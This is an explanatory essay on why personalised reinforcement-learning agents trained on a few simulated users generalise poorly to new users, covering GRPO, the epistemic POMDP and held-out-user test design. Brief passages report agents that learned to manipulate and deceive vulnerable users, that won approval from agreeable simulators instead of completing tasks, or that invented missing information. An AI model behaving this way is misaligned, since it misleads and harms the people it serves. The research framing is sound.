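# The generalisation gap between training users and held-out users in personalised reinforcement-learning agents

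## Personalised agents, simulated users and the gap

A personalised agent is a program that adapts its behaviour to the person it serves, so two people who make the same request may get different treatment. Most such agents now run on large language models. They converse, call software tools, and choose each step partly from known or inferred information about the user. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, write this as a policy, a rule for choosing the next action, that takes the user's preferences as one of its inputs. Developers often train the policy by reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts, the outcome is scored, and better-scoring behaviour is made more likely. The training users are usually simulated, and there may be only a dozen of them. When the agent then serves people who resemble none of these users, its score may drop, and the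 size of that drop is the generalisation gap.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, trained a coding assistant with simulated users. The assistant receives a bug report that the researchers have cut from about 194 words to about 11, and it can ask the user questions. Another language model, GPT-5-Nano, plays the user. The simulated users differ in how they want the assistant to ask. One answers only multiple-choice questions and otherwise replies "I don't know", another takes questions only at the start, and a third wants no questions. The researchers trained the assistant on twelve such preferences and tested it on eight new ones, including a user who speaks only Italian and a user who wants a joke in every question. The new preferences test whether the assistant has learned to adapt to users' preferences in general or only to the twelve in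 training. In this experiment the skill carried over, as the assistant's score on the eight unfamiliar preferences rose during training.

### The loop between agent and user

Reinforcement learning needs something that reacts to the agent. For a personalised agent, that something is the user. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, break one turn of the exchange into two steps, the agent's reply and the user's answer to it:

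$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\text{reply} \mid h_t), \qquad m_{t+1} \sim q(\text{message} \mid h_t, a_t, c).$$

Here $h_t$ is the conversation so far, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $a_t$ is the agent's reply, sampled from that policy. The user simulator $q$ takes the reply and its own instructions $c$ and produces the user's next message, $m_{t+1}$. Both messages are added to the conversation history, and the loop repeats until the task ends or the turn limit is reached. One complete conversation is called a rollout, and each rollout receives a reward.

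The simulated user affects training in two ways. It writes the next message, which determines what the agent sees, and in many set-ups the same model also assigns the reward. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) use Claude Sonnet 4 for both in *PB-GRPO*. One of their characters is Yining Luo, a 20-year-old design student whose father keeps comparing her with a more successful cousin. She begins by saying that she feels worn out. Her script says that she wants somebody to listen and that advice makes her withdraw, but the agent never sees this. She opens up if the agent acknowledges the pressure she is under, and her answers get shorter if it proposes a plan. The conversation lasts at most eight rounds, and a judge then scores all of it between 0 and 1 against a rubric that includes her hidden wish.

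People could in principle play Yining's part, but Phan and colleagues give the usual reasons why they seldom do: human conversations are costly, hard to reproduce and hard to scale. Sun and colleagues trained their coding assistant for 200 steps with a batch size of 64 and eight rollouts per prompt, which is roughly 100,000 rollouts if the batch counts prompts. At the 5 dollars per task they paid participants in their later user study, using people for that training run would have cost about half a million dollars. The usual training algorithm also needs the same user to go through the same request several times with no memory of earlier attempts, which is possible with a program that researchers can reset but not with a person.

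A few systems learn from live users. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares eight user-facing training methods, of which one, OpenClaw-RL, does so. Systems that do not learn from live users lose some realism, and the loss can be large. Phan and colleagues report that the same agent completed 63.6% of customer-service tasks with real users and 82.4–84.4% with simulators built on leading commercial models.

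### The user type as a hidden context

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function. In a conversation, the state is the dialogue so far and the action is the agent's next message.

This model cannot represent differences between users. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, addressed this by adding a hidden, constant parameter, which they called the context. Their example was a website with no prior information about its visitors. Age, gender and device influence how visitors behave, but the site can infer these only from clicks. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, later used the contextual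 model to define what it means to test an agent outside its training conditions. In their version, the context determines where an episode starts, how the state changes, what the agent observes and what earns reward, but not which actions are available. The context can change only between episodes. In their medical example, each patient is a context. Patients react differently to the same treatment, so treating a new patient means generalising to a new context.

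For a personalised agent, the context is the user type, meaning the fixed traits that distinguish one user from another. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) formalise this for conversation in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*. The next state follows $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, u)$ and the reward is $\mathcal{R}(s_t, a_t \mid u)$, where $u$ is the user type. The same message $a_t$ at the same point $s_t$ in a dialogue can therefore draw different replies from different users and earn different rewards. The agent observes $s_t$ but not $u$, so the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process. The agent can, however, treat the user's replies as evidence about $u$.

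Experiments differ in how much of the user type they hide from the agent, and this changes what a test with new users measures. In the coding experiment, the untrained model already followed the preference for questions in JSON almost every time, so its instructions very probably stated the preference. Handling a new user in that experiment therefore means following an unfamiliar instruction. The agent that talks to Yining has to infer the preference itself, a skill that is harder to transfer to new users.

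Assuming that a user's type is fixed is also a simplification. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Dynamic Contexts*, study contexts that change with the history of the interaction, as when a viewer's behaviour changes in response to a system's film recommendations. Most experiments with simulated users omit these changes, and Wang and colleagues list this omission among the limitations of their own experiments.

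### Two averages and the difference between them

Write $V(\pi, u)$ for the reward that policy $\pi$ can expect with a user of type $u$, averaged over tasks and over the chance element in both parties' messages. With $n$ training users $u_1, \dots, u_n$, training tries to maximise

$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} V(\pi, u_i).$$

The developer wants a high value of something else,

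$$J_{\text{pop}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim P}\,[V(\pi, u)],$$

where $P$ is the distribution of user types in the whole population that the agent will serve. The generalisation gap is the first score minus the second:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J_{\text{pop}}(\pi).$$

Computing $J_{\text{pop}}$ would require every possible user, so researchers estimate it with the average score over held-out users, whom they exclude from both training and model selection. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad, 2024) notes that the training and held-out sets must not share members, though their ranges may overlap. If the training users include a patient one and an impatient one, serving a held-out user of middling patience requires interpolation, while serving one more impatient than anyone in training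 requires extrapolation.

In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, to serve simulated shop customers who state every detail clearly. The trained model completed 53.9% of test tasks with such customers. When each sentence of the customer's reply had a 40% chance of reaching the agent only as the word "inaudible", success fell by 12.7 points to 41.2%. The untrained model's success rate fell even further between the same two groups, from 46.7% to 32.0%, so the harder customers alone could account for a drop of that size.

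Kirk and colleagues define the gap in the same way and warn against relying on it alone. A policy that acts at random will probably have a gap of zero, and a method can narrow the gap by doing worse with the training users. Bao and colleagues' second policy, trained with the degraded customers, scored 39.2% with them and 47.1% with the clear-spoken ones. Its gap is therefore minus 7.9 points, but it scored below the first policy with both groups. Kirk and colleagues therefore give priority to the score on the test set and use the gap as a supplement, for breaking ties and for cases where somebody needs assurance that deployment will resemble training.

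### How GRPO turns scores into updates

The coding assistant, Yining's listener and the shop assistant all learned through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning in language models, introduced GRPO.

The algorithm addresses a simple difficulty. A reward of 0.7 means little until one knows what the agent usually gets in that situation, since some users are easy to please. The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy itself, to predict the usual reward. GRPO does without that network. It runs the same prompt several times and uses the group's own average as the baseline. If the rewards in a group have mean $\bar{R}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_R$, a rollout with reward $R_i$ has the advantage

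$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}.$$

Suppose the agent talks to Yining four times from the same opening line, with these invented scores:

| What the agent does | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listens throughout | 0.9 | +0.4 | +1.26 |
| Listens, then slips in a suggestion | 0.7 | +0.2 | +0.63 |
| Offers a timetable | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.63 |
| Holds up successful designers as models | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.26 |

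The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 0.316. GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) that the agent wrote in a rollout that rollout's advantage, then adjusts the parameters to make tokens with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. For each token it maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

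where $\rho$ is the token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. Once a favoured token has become more likely by the factor $1+\varepsilon$, pushing it further gains nothing, which discourages any single batch from changing the policy drastically. *DeepSeekMath* also subtracts a penalty for straying from a reference copy of the model.

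Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to groups whose scores vary little. If the four scores had been 0.52, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48, the advantages would have been the same, even though the four conversations were almost equally good. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a general account of such training methods, lists this among GRPO's trade-offs. If all four scores are equal, every numerator is zero and the agent learns nothing from that group.

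The comparison stays within one prompt, and so within one user, which removes the effect of differences in how demanding users are. But all users share the same policy parameters. A user who wanted practical advice might reverse the order of the four scores, and a single policy can satisfy both that user and Yining only by telling them apart. The calculation includes no users outside the training set.

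### Four kinds of novelty

A claim that an agent "generalises" can rest on quite different tests. Sun and colleagues ran four of them on their coding assistant.

Giving the assistant a new task for a known user changes only the task. The assistant had been trained only to locate the functions that a fix would change. When asked to carry out the whole repair from a vague request, it succeeded about 36% of the time, up from 29% before training.

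A new user type in the same simulator is the same language model with a new script. This is true of the eight held-out preferences and of the 100 held-out characters with whom Wang and colleagues tested their listener. Sun and colleagues also trained a comparison agent without any reward for respecting preferences. Its score on the held-out preferences improved at first and declined after about 100 steps; for the user who wants JSON, it fell from about 1.00 to about 0.30. The agent seems to have come to neglect preferences altogether, so the decline is probably not a failure to generalise. Its score on the main task, averaged over all twenty preferences, familiar and unfamiliar, ended at 47.3, against 69.1 for the untrained model.

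A new simulator uses the same script but has a different model play the user. The fully trained assistant scored 89.3 for respecting preferences with GPT-5-Nano, the model it was trained with. With four other models as the user, it scored between 83.3 and 95.9, twice above the training figure and twice below. All five models come from OpenAI, so this is a fairly easy test.

Replacing a simulated user with a real person changes everything at once, including wording, patience and the standard of judgement. Sun and colleagues also tried this, with 33 participants who had programming experience.

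The gap between training users and held-out users concerns new user types, new simulators and real people. A new task for a known user is the ordinary problem of generalisation in machine learning, and it matters here mainly because it can confound the other tests. *PerceptUI* (2026) gives an example from a related problem, predicting how people will judge a user interface's design. Performance fell when either the questions or the participants were new, and fell most when both were. Testing only the combination would not have shown how much of the loss came from the participants.

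## Why an agent fitted to a fixed set of users fails on new ones

GRPO compares an agent's rollouts with one another, and all of them come from conversations with training users. If two policies earn the same reward from every one of those users, GRPO does not favour the one that would also suit new users. A small set of simulated users leaves many such ties. Sometimes the policy that suits new users scores slightly lower in training, and GRPO then moves the agent away from it.

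### Cues that identify a training user

Suppose one of twelve training users types without capital letters and likes short answers. The agent could learn to find out how much detail a person wants, or it could learn to give short answers to anyone who types in lower case. The second strategy earns the same reward in training and needs only the user's first message. Four yes-or-no features of that message have sixteen possible combinations, enough to give each of the twelve users a different one. An agent that has learned each user's combination and how to respond to it has memorised its training users. It gives a short answer to a new user who types in lower case but wants a full explanation.

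Some cues match the training users' preferences by chance. Suppose a message has 1,000 features unrelated to which of two options a person prefers, each matching the preference half the time. With eight training users, about four of these features will, on average, match all eight preferences (1,000/2⁸ ≈ 3.9). With twenty users, the expected number falls to about 0.001.

Reinforcement learning can train an agent to act on a cue that few users display. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on feedback from simulated users, some of whom gave good ratings to harmful replies. Even when these users made up only 2% of the population, the model learned to recognise them from cues in their earlier interactions, and it behaved harmfully with them and properly with nearly everyone else. The experiment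 was about manipulation, so it does not show whether the cues would have held for new users.

People of the same type can also give different signals. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares how language models' answers shift when a name, an explicit description, earlier conversation or dialect signals the user's race. The shifts produced by names and by explicit descriptions correlated at about 0.84. Those produced by conversation history correlated with the shifts from other cues at about 0.7, and those produced by African American English at about 0.49. An agent that has learned to serve a type of user through one signal may therefore treat a new user of the same type differently if that person gives a different signal.

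### Habits of the simulator

The same language model usually plays every training user, so they all share its habits, whereas a cue distinguishes one user from the rest. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes simulated users who approve work despite errors or missing requirements and then request the next item. If approval earns the reward, an agent gains nothing by doing the work properly. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) similarly warns that when simulators agree with the agent's mistakes, the agent learns to win their approval instead of completing the task.

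The problem remains even when the user simulator does not determine the reward. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trains an agent to serve customers by changing records in a database, and the reward depends on whether the database ends in the right state. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer during training. Its temperature, which controls how much its wording varies, was 0.1 for one agent and 1.0 for another. The agent trained with the more predictable customer reached higher rewards, and did so sooner.

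The ranking changed when GPT-4.1 played the customer instead. On retail tasks, the agent trained at low temperature peaked at around 600 to 700 training steps and then declined sharply, while the other agent held steady or improved and eventually overtook it. The first agent showed no decline when DeepSeek-V3.2, the training simulator, played the customer, so a developer who tested only with that simulator would have kept the wrong agent. *LOGIGEN* suggests that the agent had found phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable responses from a predictable customer, which is plausible but inferred from the curves.

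Changing the user simulator may have little effect on an agent that has not adapted to a particular one. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools and consult a user, tested an agent built on GPT-5.5 with several models acting as the user. The agent's two completion scores had standard deviations of only 2.2 and 1.4 across those models. The large drop in *LOGIGEN* therefore probably comes from the training and not from GPT-4.1 being a difficult user.

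### Why the agent stops asking

A question is worth asking only if the answer might change what the agent does next. Let $p_i$ be the probability, given the conversation so far, that the user is of type $i$, and let $r(a,i)$ be the reward for treating that user in way $a$. The most that a perfectly informative answer can add is

$$\sum_i p_i \max_a r(a,i) \;-\; \max_a \sum_i p_i\, r(a,i).$$

With two equally likely types, and a reward of 1 for the right treatment and 0 for the wrong one, the expected gain from asking is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the first message already reveals the type, the agent can expect a reward of 1 without asking, so the answer adds nothing. An agent with a dozen familiar users can be in that position at the start of every training conversation. If asking then has any drawback, such as an extra turn or a little impatience, it lowers the total reward, and the agent learns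 not to ask.

Agents can stop learning from users' answers even when the first message leaves out much of what they need to know. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on tasks that required it to question a simulated user. In one task, the model had to infer a user's hidden preferences by asking the user to compare pairs of items. In another, it had to question a patient before choosing among possible answers to a medical question. The reward, which depended only on the final result, rose during training, but the questions did not become more informative.

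The researchers then replaced every answer from the patient with "Unknown". The untrained model's score fell from 41.25 to 30.50, and the trained model's from 61.00 to 55.50. The trained model therefore kept about nine-tenths of its score without any information from the patient. Training also raised a measure of how consistently the model kept its initial belief, from 78.7 to 92.8.

Zou and colleagues trace this failure to two weaknesses, asking poor questions and making poor use of the answers, each of which makes the other harder to correct in training. A good question earns no credit if the agent ignores the answer, and an agent that asks poor questions gets little practice in using good answers. To test the first effect, they kept the agent's questions fixed and had a better reasoner interpret the replies. Informative questions then correlated more strongly with reward. Rewarding the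 agent for learning about the user addresses this problem directly, whereas adding users may not.

Agents can also fail even when they ask for help. In the error analysis in *AppWorld-UL*, some agents notice a problem with the task but invent the missing information. Others ask too vaguely to get useful help, or receive a good answer and then break an earlier requirement.

### The epistemic POMDP

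*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) explains in general terms why the best policy in training can be the wrong one afterwards. Its example is a robot that feeds the otters in a zoo. The robot can find them by peeking through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or by reading a hand-drawn map that marks the right enclosure. In the training zoos it can learn every map perfectly, so it stops peeking. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, peeking would have worked better.

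The map shows exactly where the otters are, so by the usual definition the robot observes everything it needs. What it lacks is knowledge of how to read maps in general, because the training zoos are consistent with many different ways of reading them. The researchers treat each possibility as a separate Markov decision process $M$. Given the training data $D$, a probability distribution $P(M \mid D)$ describes how plausible each one is. They then imagine that every test episode begins by drawing one $M$ from this distribution without telling the agent which. The result is a partially observable problem, the epistemic POMDP ("epistemic" because the hidden part is a gap in the agent's knowledge), and a policy's score in it is

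$$J_{\text{po}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\,[J_M(\pi)].$$

If the prior beliefs behind $P(M \mid D)$ are right, the policy's score averaged over $P(M \mid D)$ equals its expected score at test time. Ordinary training instead maximises the score in the training contexts alone, as if they left no uncertainty about the other contexts.

A personalised agent already cannot observe the user's type directly. The epistemic POMDP adds uncertainty about what the user's signals mean. For example, an agent may detect that a new user types in lower case without having learned what that implies for people outside the training set.

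#### Guessing the same label again and again

Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the problem with Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. The agent guesses a picture's category, and the episode ends when it is correct. After each wrong guess, it loses a point and tries again with the same picture, up to 20 times. They trained the agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action.

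The trained agent always gives the same answer to the same picture. That is ideal in training, where the answer is right, but if its first guess on a new picture is wrong, it repeats that guess until time runs out. Two simple changes improved test scores. One version guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other tried the categories in order, from most to least likely. All three versions did equally well in training, so the difference appeared only in testing.

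Suppose the first guess is right for 90% of new pictures. The stubborn agent then averages 0.1 × 20 = 2 mistakes per picture. Guessing at random after the first mistake reduces this to about 0.9, and elimination reduces it to between 0.1 and 0.9, depending on how good the later guesses are.

Rahme (2022), in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*, makes the same point with photographs of animals. Even an agent that guesses at random will eventually name the animal, while one that always gives the same answer may never do so. The equivalent in conversation is an agent that keeps offering advice after the user has shown they don't want it.

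An agent can rule out wrong labels it has already tried only if it remembers them. Without memory, its best policy here is to pick each label with a probability proportional to the square root of the probability that the label is right. For example, if only two labels are possible, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the agent should choose them 75% and 25% of the time.

#### When every training user favours the wrong action

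Two of the paper's results are closely related to asking questions. In the first, an action gives a reward of 1 in 99% of the possible worlds and a penalty of more than 99 in the remaining 1%. Always taking the action is the best policy in nearly every world, yet on average it does worse than tossing a coin to choose between acting and doing nothing.

The other result concerns two equally likely worlds and three actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 in the first world and −2 in the second, action B does the reverse, and action C gives 0 in both. An agent that knows which world it is in should never choose C, but one that doesn't know, and has no memory to learn from its mistakes, should always choose C because A and B each average −0.5. A clarifying question is often like C. It may be the second-best move with every training user and still be the best move with a new one. Blending the best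 policies for each training user won't produce the question, because none of those policies includes it.

Adding randomness to every decision does not solve the problem either. Ghosh and colleagues construct a branching maze whose exit is at either the far left or the far right. The best memoryless policy picks a side at random at the first fork and then sticks to it, whereas a policy that is a little random at every fork usually ends up somewhere in the middle. An agent therefore has to randomise where it doesn't know which action is right and act consistently elsewhere.

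#### An ensemble that disagrees about unfamiliar cases

Nobody can compute $P(M \mid D)$ exactly for a realistic problem. The paper's practical method, LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), approximates it by resampling:

1. Draw several overlapping samples from the training contexts, with replacement.
2. Train a separate policy $\pi_i$ on each sample.
3. Penalise each policy for straying from a combined policy, which gives every action the highest probability that any member gives it, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.
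4. Use the combined policy at test time.

Each member minimises

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{RL}}(\pi_i) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s))\big], \qquad \pi(a \mid s) \propto \max_j \pi_j(a \mid s),$$

where the first term is the usual training loss, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. If one member chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and another with 0.2 and 0.8, the maxima are 0.9 and 0.8, and the combined policy chooses at about 53% to 47%. Where the members agree, it stays close to their common choice.

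The researchers tested LEEP on four games from Procgen, a set of video games that generate new levels automatically. All four had a known large gap between training and test scores. They used four policies and 200 training levels, and compared LEEP with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). LEEP earned higher test scores than PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it in BigFish, and its generalisation gap was smaller in all four. With only 50 training levels in Maze, the PPO agent's test score fell during training and finished below that of the random policy it had started from, a decline that LEEP avoided.

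An ensemble without LEEP's penalty also beat the ordinary agent, but by less than LEEP did, so part of the benefit comes from having several policies. Averaging the members' probabilities instead of taking the maximum lowered the test score.

These results are from 2021 and involve small networks and no users. Ghosh and colleagues call four samples a crude approximation. For a language-model agent, the same method would mean training several copies of the model. LEEP's members also have no memory, so the method teaches an agent to hedge but not to ask a question and use the answer. The analysis of the problem is more useful for personalised agents than LEEP itself.

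### A worked example: guess or ask

Suppose a cue in the first message correctly predicts what each of $n$ training users wants. The agent can guess from the cue, which earns a reward of 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. It can also ask first, which always earns 0.9 because the extra turn carries a penalty of 0.1. Guessing always earns 1 in training, so the agent learns to guess.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, so this small difference in reward between guessing and asking becomes a strong preference for guessing. In a group of two guesses and two questions, the advantages are +1 for guessing and −1 for asking, and they would be the same if the penalty for a question were only 0.01. Training longer on the same users repeats this comparison without adding any user for whom the cue fails.

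How likely is the cue to fail for the next person? Let $\theta$ be the share of all users for whom it works, and suppose that every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 was equally plausible beforehand. The probability that it works for $n$ users in a row is $\theta^n$, so after $n$ successes the probability of another is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 \theta^{n+1}\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^{n}\,d\theta} = \frac{n+1}{n+2},$$

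and the probability of failure is $1/(n+2)$. Asking is better when this exceeds 0.1, which means for $n$ below 8.

| Training users | Guessing, in training | Guessing, expected with a new user | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.9 |

If the penalty for asking a question is $c$, asking is better than guessing when the number of training users, $n$, is below $1/c - 2$. With a penalty of 0.02, for example, asking is better for up to 47 training users. Guessing has the higher training score in every row, including those where it is the worse choice for a new user.

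If the cue fails for half of new users, the guessing agent earns 0.5 on average with new users, which gives it a generalisation gap of 0.5. An agent that asks earns 0.9 with everybody, so it has no gap.

The calculation assumes that training users and new users are independent draws from one population. Simulated users whose scripts come from a single template violate this assumption, so a perfect record among them is weak evidence about real people. The uniform prior is also a choice, and a developer with good reason to trust the cue would stop asking sooner. Finally, the formula assumes that the cue was chosen in advance, so an agent that searches thousands of features and keeps whichever happens to fit has much less reason for confidence, as in the example of the 1,000 coin-toss features.

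The rewards are simplified too. Real users sometimes misunderstand a question or do not know what they want, so asking does not always earn the 0.9 reward. A wrong guess may earn more than 0 if the user can correct it, but it may also cause errors later in the conversation. The example also includes only two policies. A third could guess when the cue is familiar and ask when it is not, but it would score 1.0 in training, the same as always guessing, so training would not favour it.

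### Evidence from agents in new environments

If the argument so far is right, reinforcement learning should bring large gains in training conditions and much smaller gains, or losses, elsewhere. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, tested this across tasks instead of users. They trained two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 with GRPO in one environment at a time: an online shop (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft), a simulated household (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). They then tested every trained agent in all five.

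Training usually improved scores in unfamiliar environments, but only slightly. The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, gained an average of about 41 points in the environment it was trained in and 3.44 in the others. The smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, gained about 51 and 3.32. In unfamiliar environments, 5 of the larger model's 20 scores and 7 of the smaller model's 20 were lower than before training.

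The worst case was the 7B model trained in BabyAI, whose WebShop score dropped from 28.59 to 10.25. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step. Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent came to depend on the list and could not choose valid actions without it. This dependence cannot fully explain the drop, because the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.30 to 28.36.

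*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found more widespread losses in a similar experiment with Llama-3.1-8B. In one series, the model received supervised training in three of four environments, then reinforcement learning in one. All twelve scores in the other environments fell. The earlier supervised training may explain some of the contrast with Xi and colleagues' results, since it gave the model more skill to lose.

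An experiment in the same study supports the idea that the agents had relied on incidental features of their training environment. The researchers added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the agent saw during training. Ordinary training in WebShop had lowered the model's ALFWorld score from 21.9 to 17.0, but with the added details the score rose to 25.8.

A new user is a smaller change than a new environment, because the tools, valid actions and observation format stay the same and only the user's messages and judgements differ. Neither study varied the user, so their figures are not estimates of the gap between training users and held-out users. But the mechanism that Xi and colleagues propose has a close parallel in personalised agents. A simulated user who gives every relevant detail in the first message helps the agent in the same way as BabyAI's list of actions,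 and many real users will not give that help.

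## How held-out users are chosen

A test with held-out users can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut fails for those users. Suppose one template generates every simulated user, and every user who types in lower case also wants short answers. An agent that learns to be brief with lower-case typists will do just as well with users held out at random, because they come from the same template. Researchers split users in several ways, each of which detects some failures but not others.

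### Random division by user

The simplest method is to pick some users at random and keep all their data out of training. In *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) held out 200 users per task, or a fifth of the users for tasks with fewer than 1,000. Users held out this way come from the same population as the training users, so the test detects an agent that has memorised individuals but not one that relies on patterns the whole population shares, such as those produced by a simulator.

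Held-out users also have to be distinct from training users. *PersonaFeedback* (2025), a benchmark of personalised answers, expanded 20 real user profiles into 1,700 artificial ones, an average of 85 per original. It uses 200 for testing and 1,500 for training. Unless the split kept all profiles derived from the same original together, nearly every test profile shares its original with dozens of training profiles. Dividing the 20 originals first would remove the overlap, but it would leave only a handful of independent test users.

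Some studies divide each user's data instead of dividing the users. In *Bridging Exploration and Persona* (2026), a system builds a description of a person from their earlier writing, and the researchers test it on later items. This measures how well the system predicts more of a known person's behaviour. While the system adapts, a stand-in for the user compares pairs of draft answers by consulting the person's real answer, and the researchers then score the system against that same answer. The comparisons therefore leak information about the real answer, which is harmless for this study's purpose but would spoil a test with new users. Each comparison reveals at most one bit of information, but ten can distinguish up to 1,024 possibilities.

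A held-out set can be cleanly separated from the training data and still contain too few users. *FingerTip 20K* (2025), a benchmark for assistants that operate a phone, held out three users, seven apps and four categories of intent from the training data and tested each group separately. The model scored 15.1 at suggesting tasks to new users, 14.2 with new apps and 15.2 with new intents. However, all 126 test episodes with new users came from the same three people, so the score of 15.1 is weak evidence of how well the model would do with other new users.

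### Held-out preferences in UserVille

Holding out a preference, and not just a person, guarantees that the test contains something absent from training. The most fully documented example is a coding assistant that Sun and colleagues trained with twelve preferences and tested with eight others. They call the agent PPP, for productive, proactive and personalised, and its training environment UserVille. PPP starts from Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, a 36-billion-parameter model.

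The reward for a session has three parts:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{effort}} + R_{\text{preference}}.$$

The first part measures success at the task. The second depends on how much work the agent's questions make for the user. The agent gains 0.05 if the user can answer every question from the original, uncut request. It loses 0.1 for each question the user cannot or will not answer, and 0.5 for each one that would send the user off to read code or documentation. In a preliminary experiment without these bonuses and penalties, the agent asked 4.65 questions on average, and about half were good. With them, it asked 1.10, of which 93% were good.

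The third part gives 0.05 for full compliance with the user's preference and subtracts a penalty for violations. Code checks some preferences, and the user simulator judges others against a written criterion.

| Preference | Use | Checked by | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | Training | Simulator | 0.1 per failing question |
| At least three questions | Training | Code | 1 for each questioning turn short of three |
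| No questions | Training | Code | 1 if the agent asks anything |
| Multiple-choice questions only | Training | Simulator | 0.5 per failing question |
| Questions in Italian | Testing | Simulator | 0.5 per failing question |
| Questions in valid JSON | Testing | Simulator | 0.5 per failing question |
| A joke in every question | Testing | Simulator | 0.5 per failing question |

Two of the training preferences, "no specific preference" and "can answer expert-level questions", carry no penalty. The algorithm also limits the total reward to between 0 and 1 before it compares rollouts, so an agent that fails the task completely loses at most the small bonuses by also ignoring the preference.

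For evaluation, Sun and colleagues classify each session by whether the agent followed the preference. PPP improved on the eight unseen preferences, while the agent trained without $R_{\text{preference}}$ followed them less as training went on. Since the two agents differ only in that part of the reward, the comparison is good evidence that rewarding an agent for following twelve preferences helps it follow eight others.

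The main results don't show how much worse PPP does with the eight held-out preferences than with the twelve training preferences, because they average all twenty. An average of 89 could mean 89 on both sets, or 95 on the training preferences and 80 on the held-out ones. The personalisation score also covers only sessions in which the agent asks a question. When the bug report was vague, the model asked one in about 50% of sessions before training and in 100% afterwards, so the scores before and after describe different sets of sessions. An agent could also improve its score by not asking questions of the users it handles worst.

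The held-out preferences also differ in kind from the training ones. Most of the twelve training preferences govern how many questions to ask, when to ask them and how difficult they may be. All eight held-out preferences govern how a question is written: its language, capitals, commas, length, JSON wrapping, and any code snippets or joke. The held-out set therefore doesn't test PPP on an unfamiliar rule about timing, such as one that lets the user answer only after seeing a draft of the fix.

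PPP's instructions seem to state the user's preference. The JSON score is near-perfect before training, and Sun and colleagues refer to the user's "stated preference" when describing the reward. PPP also asks only about 1.2 questions per session, which leaves hardly any room to find out by trial and error that a user wants exactly three sentences.

These instructions are also not entirely new to a language model, which has probably seen requests for JSON or capital letters long before this round of training. PPP's result is encouraging for products that let users write down their preferences, but it is little evidence about users who leave them unstated. Deleting the preference from the agent's instructions, and having the simulated user reveal it only by reacting, would test whether the agent can infer it in the same environment.

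### New combinations of familiar traits

A held-out user may have trait values that all appeared in training, but never all in the same user. Kirk and colleagues rank new combinations of known values as an easier test than values outside the training range. New combinations are also far more common. Ten traits with three values each give 59,049 combinations, so a few dozen training users can cover every single value, but almost any real user will be a new combination.

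Testing on users with new combinations of traits detects an agent that recognises whole users and looks up what each one likes, because the agent has no stored preferences for a new combination. This test does not detect an agent that has learned a separate shortcut for each trait. If users who type in lower case prefer short answers in every combination, the agent can still infer that preference from their typing.

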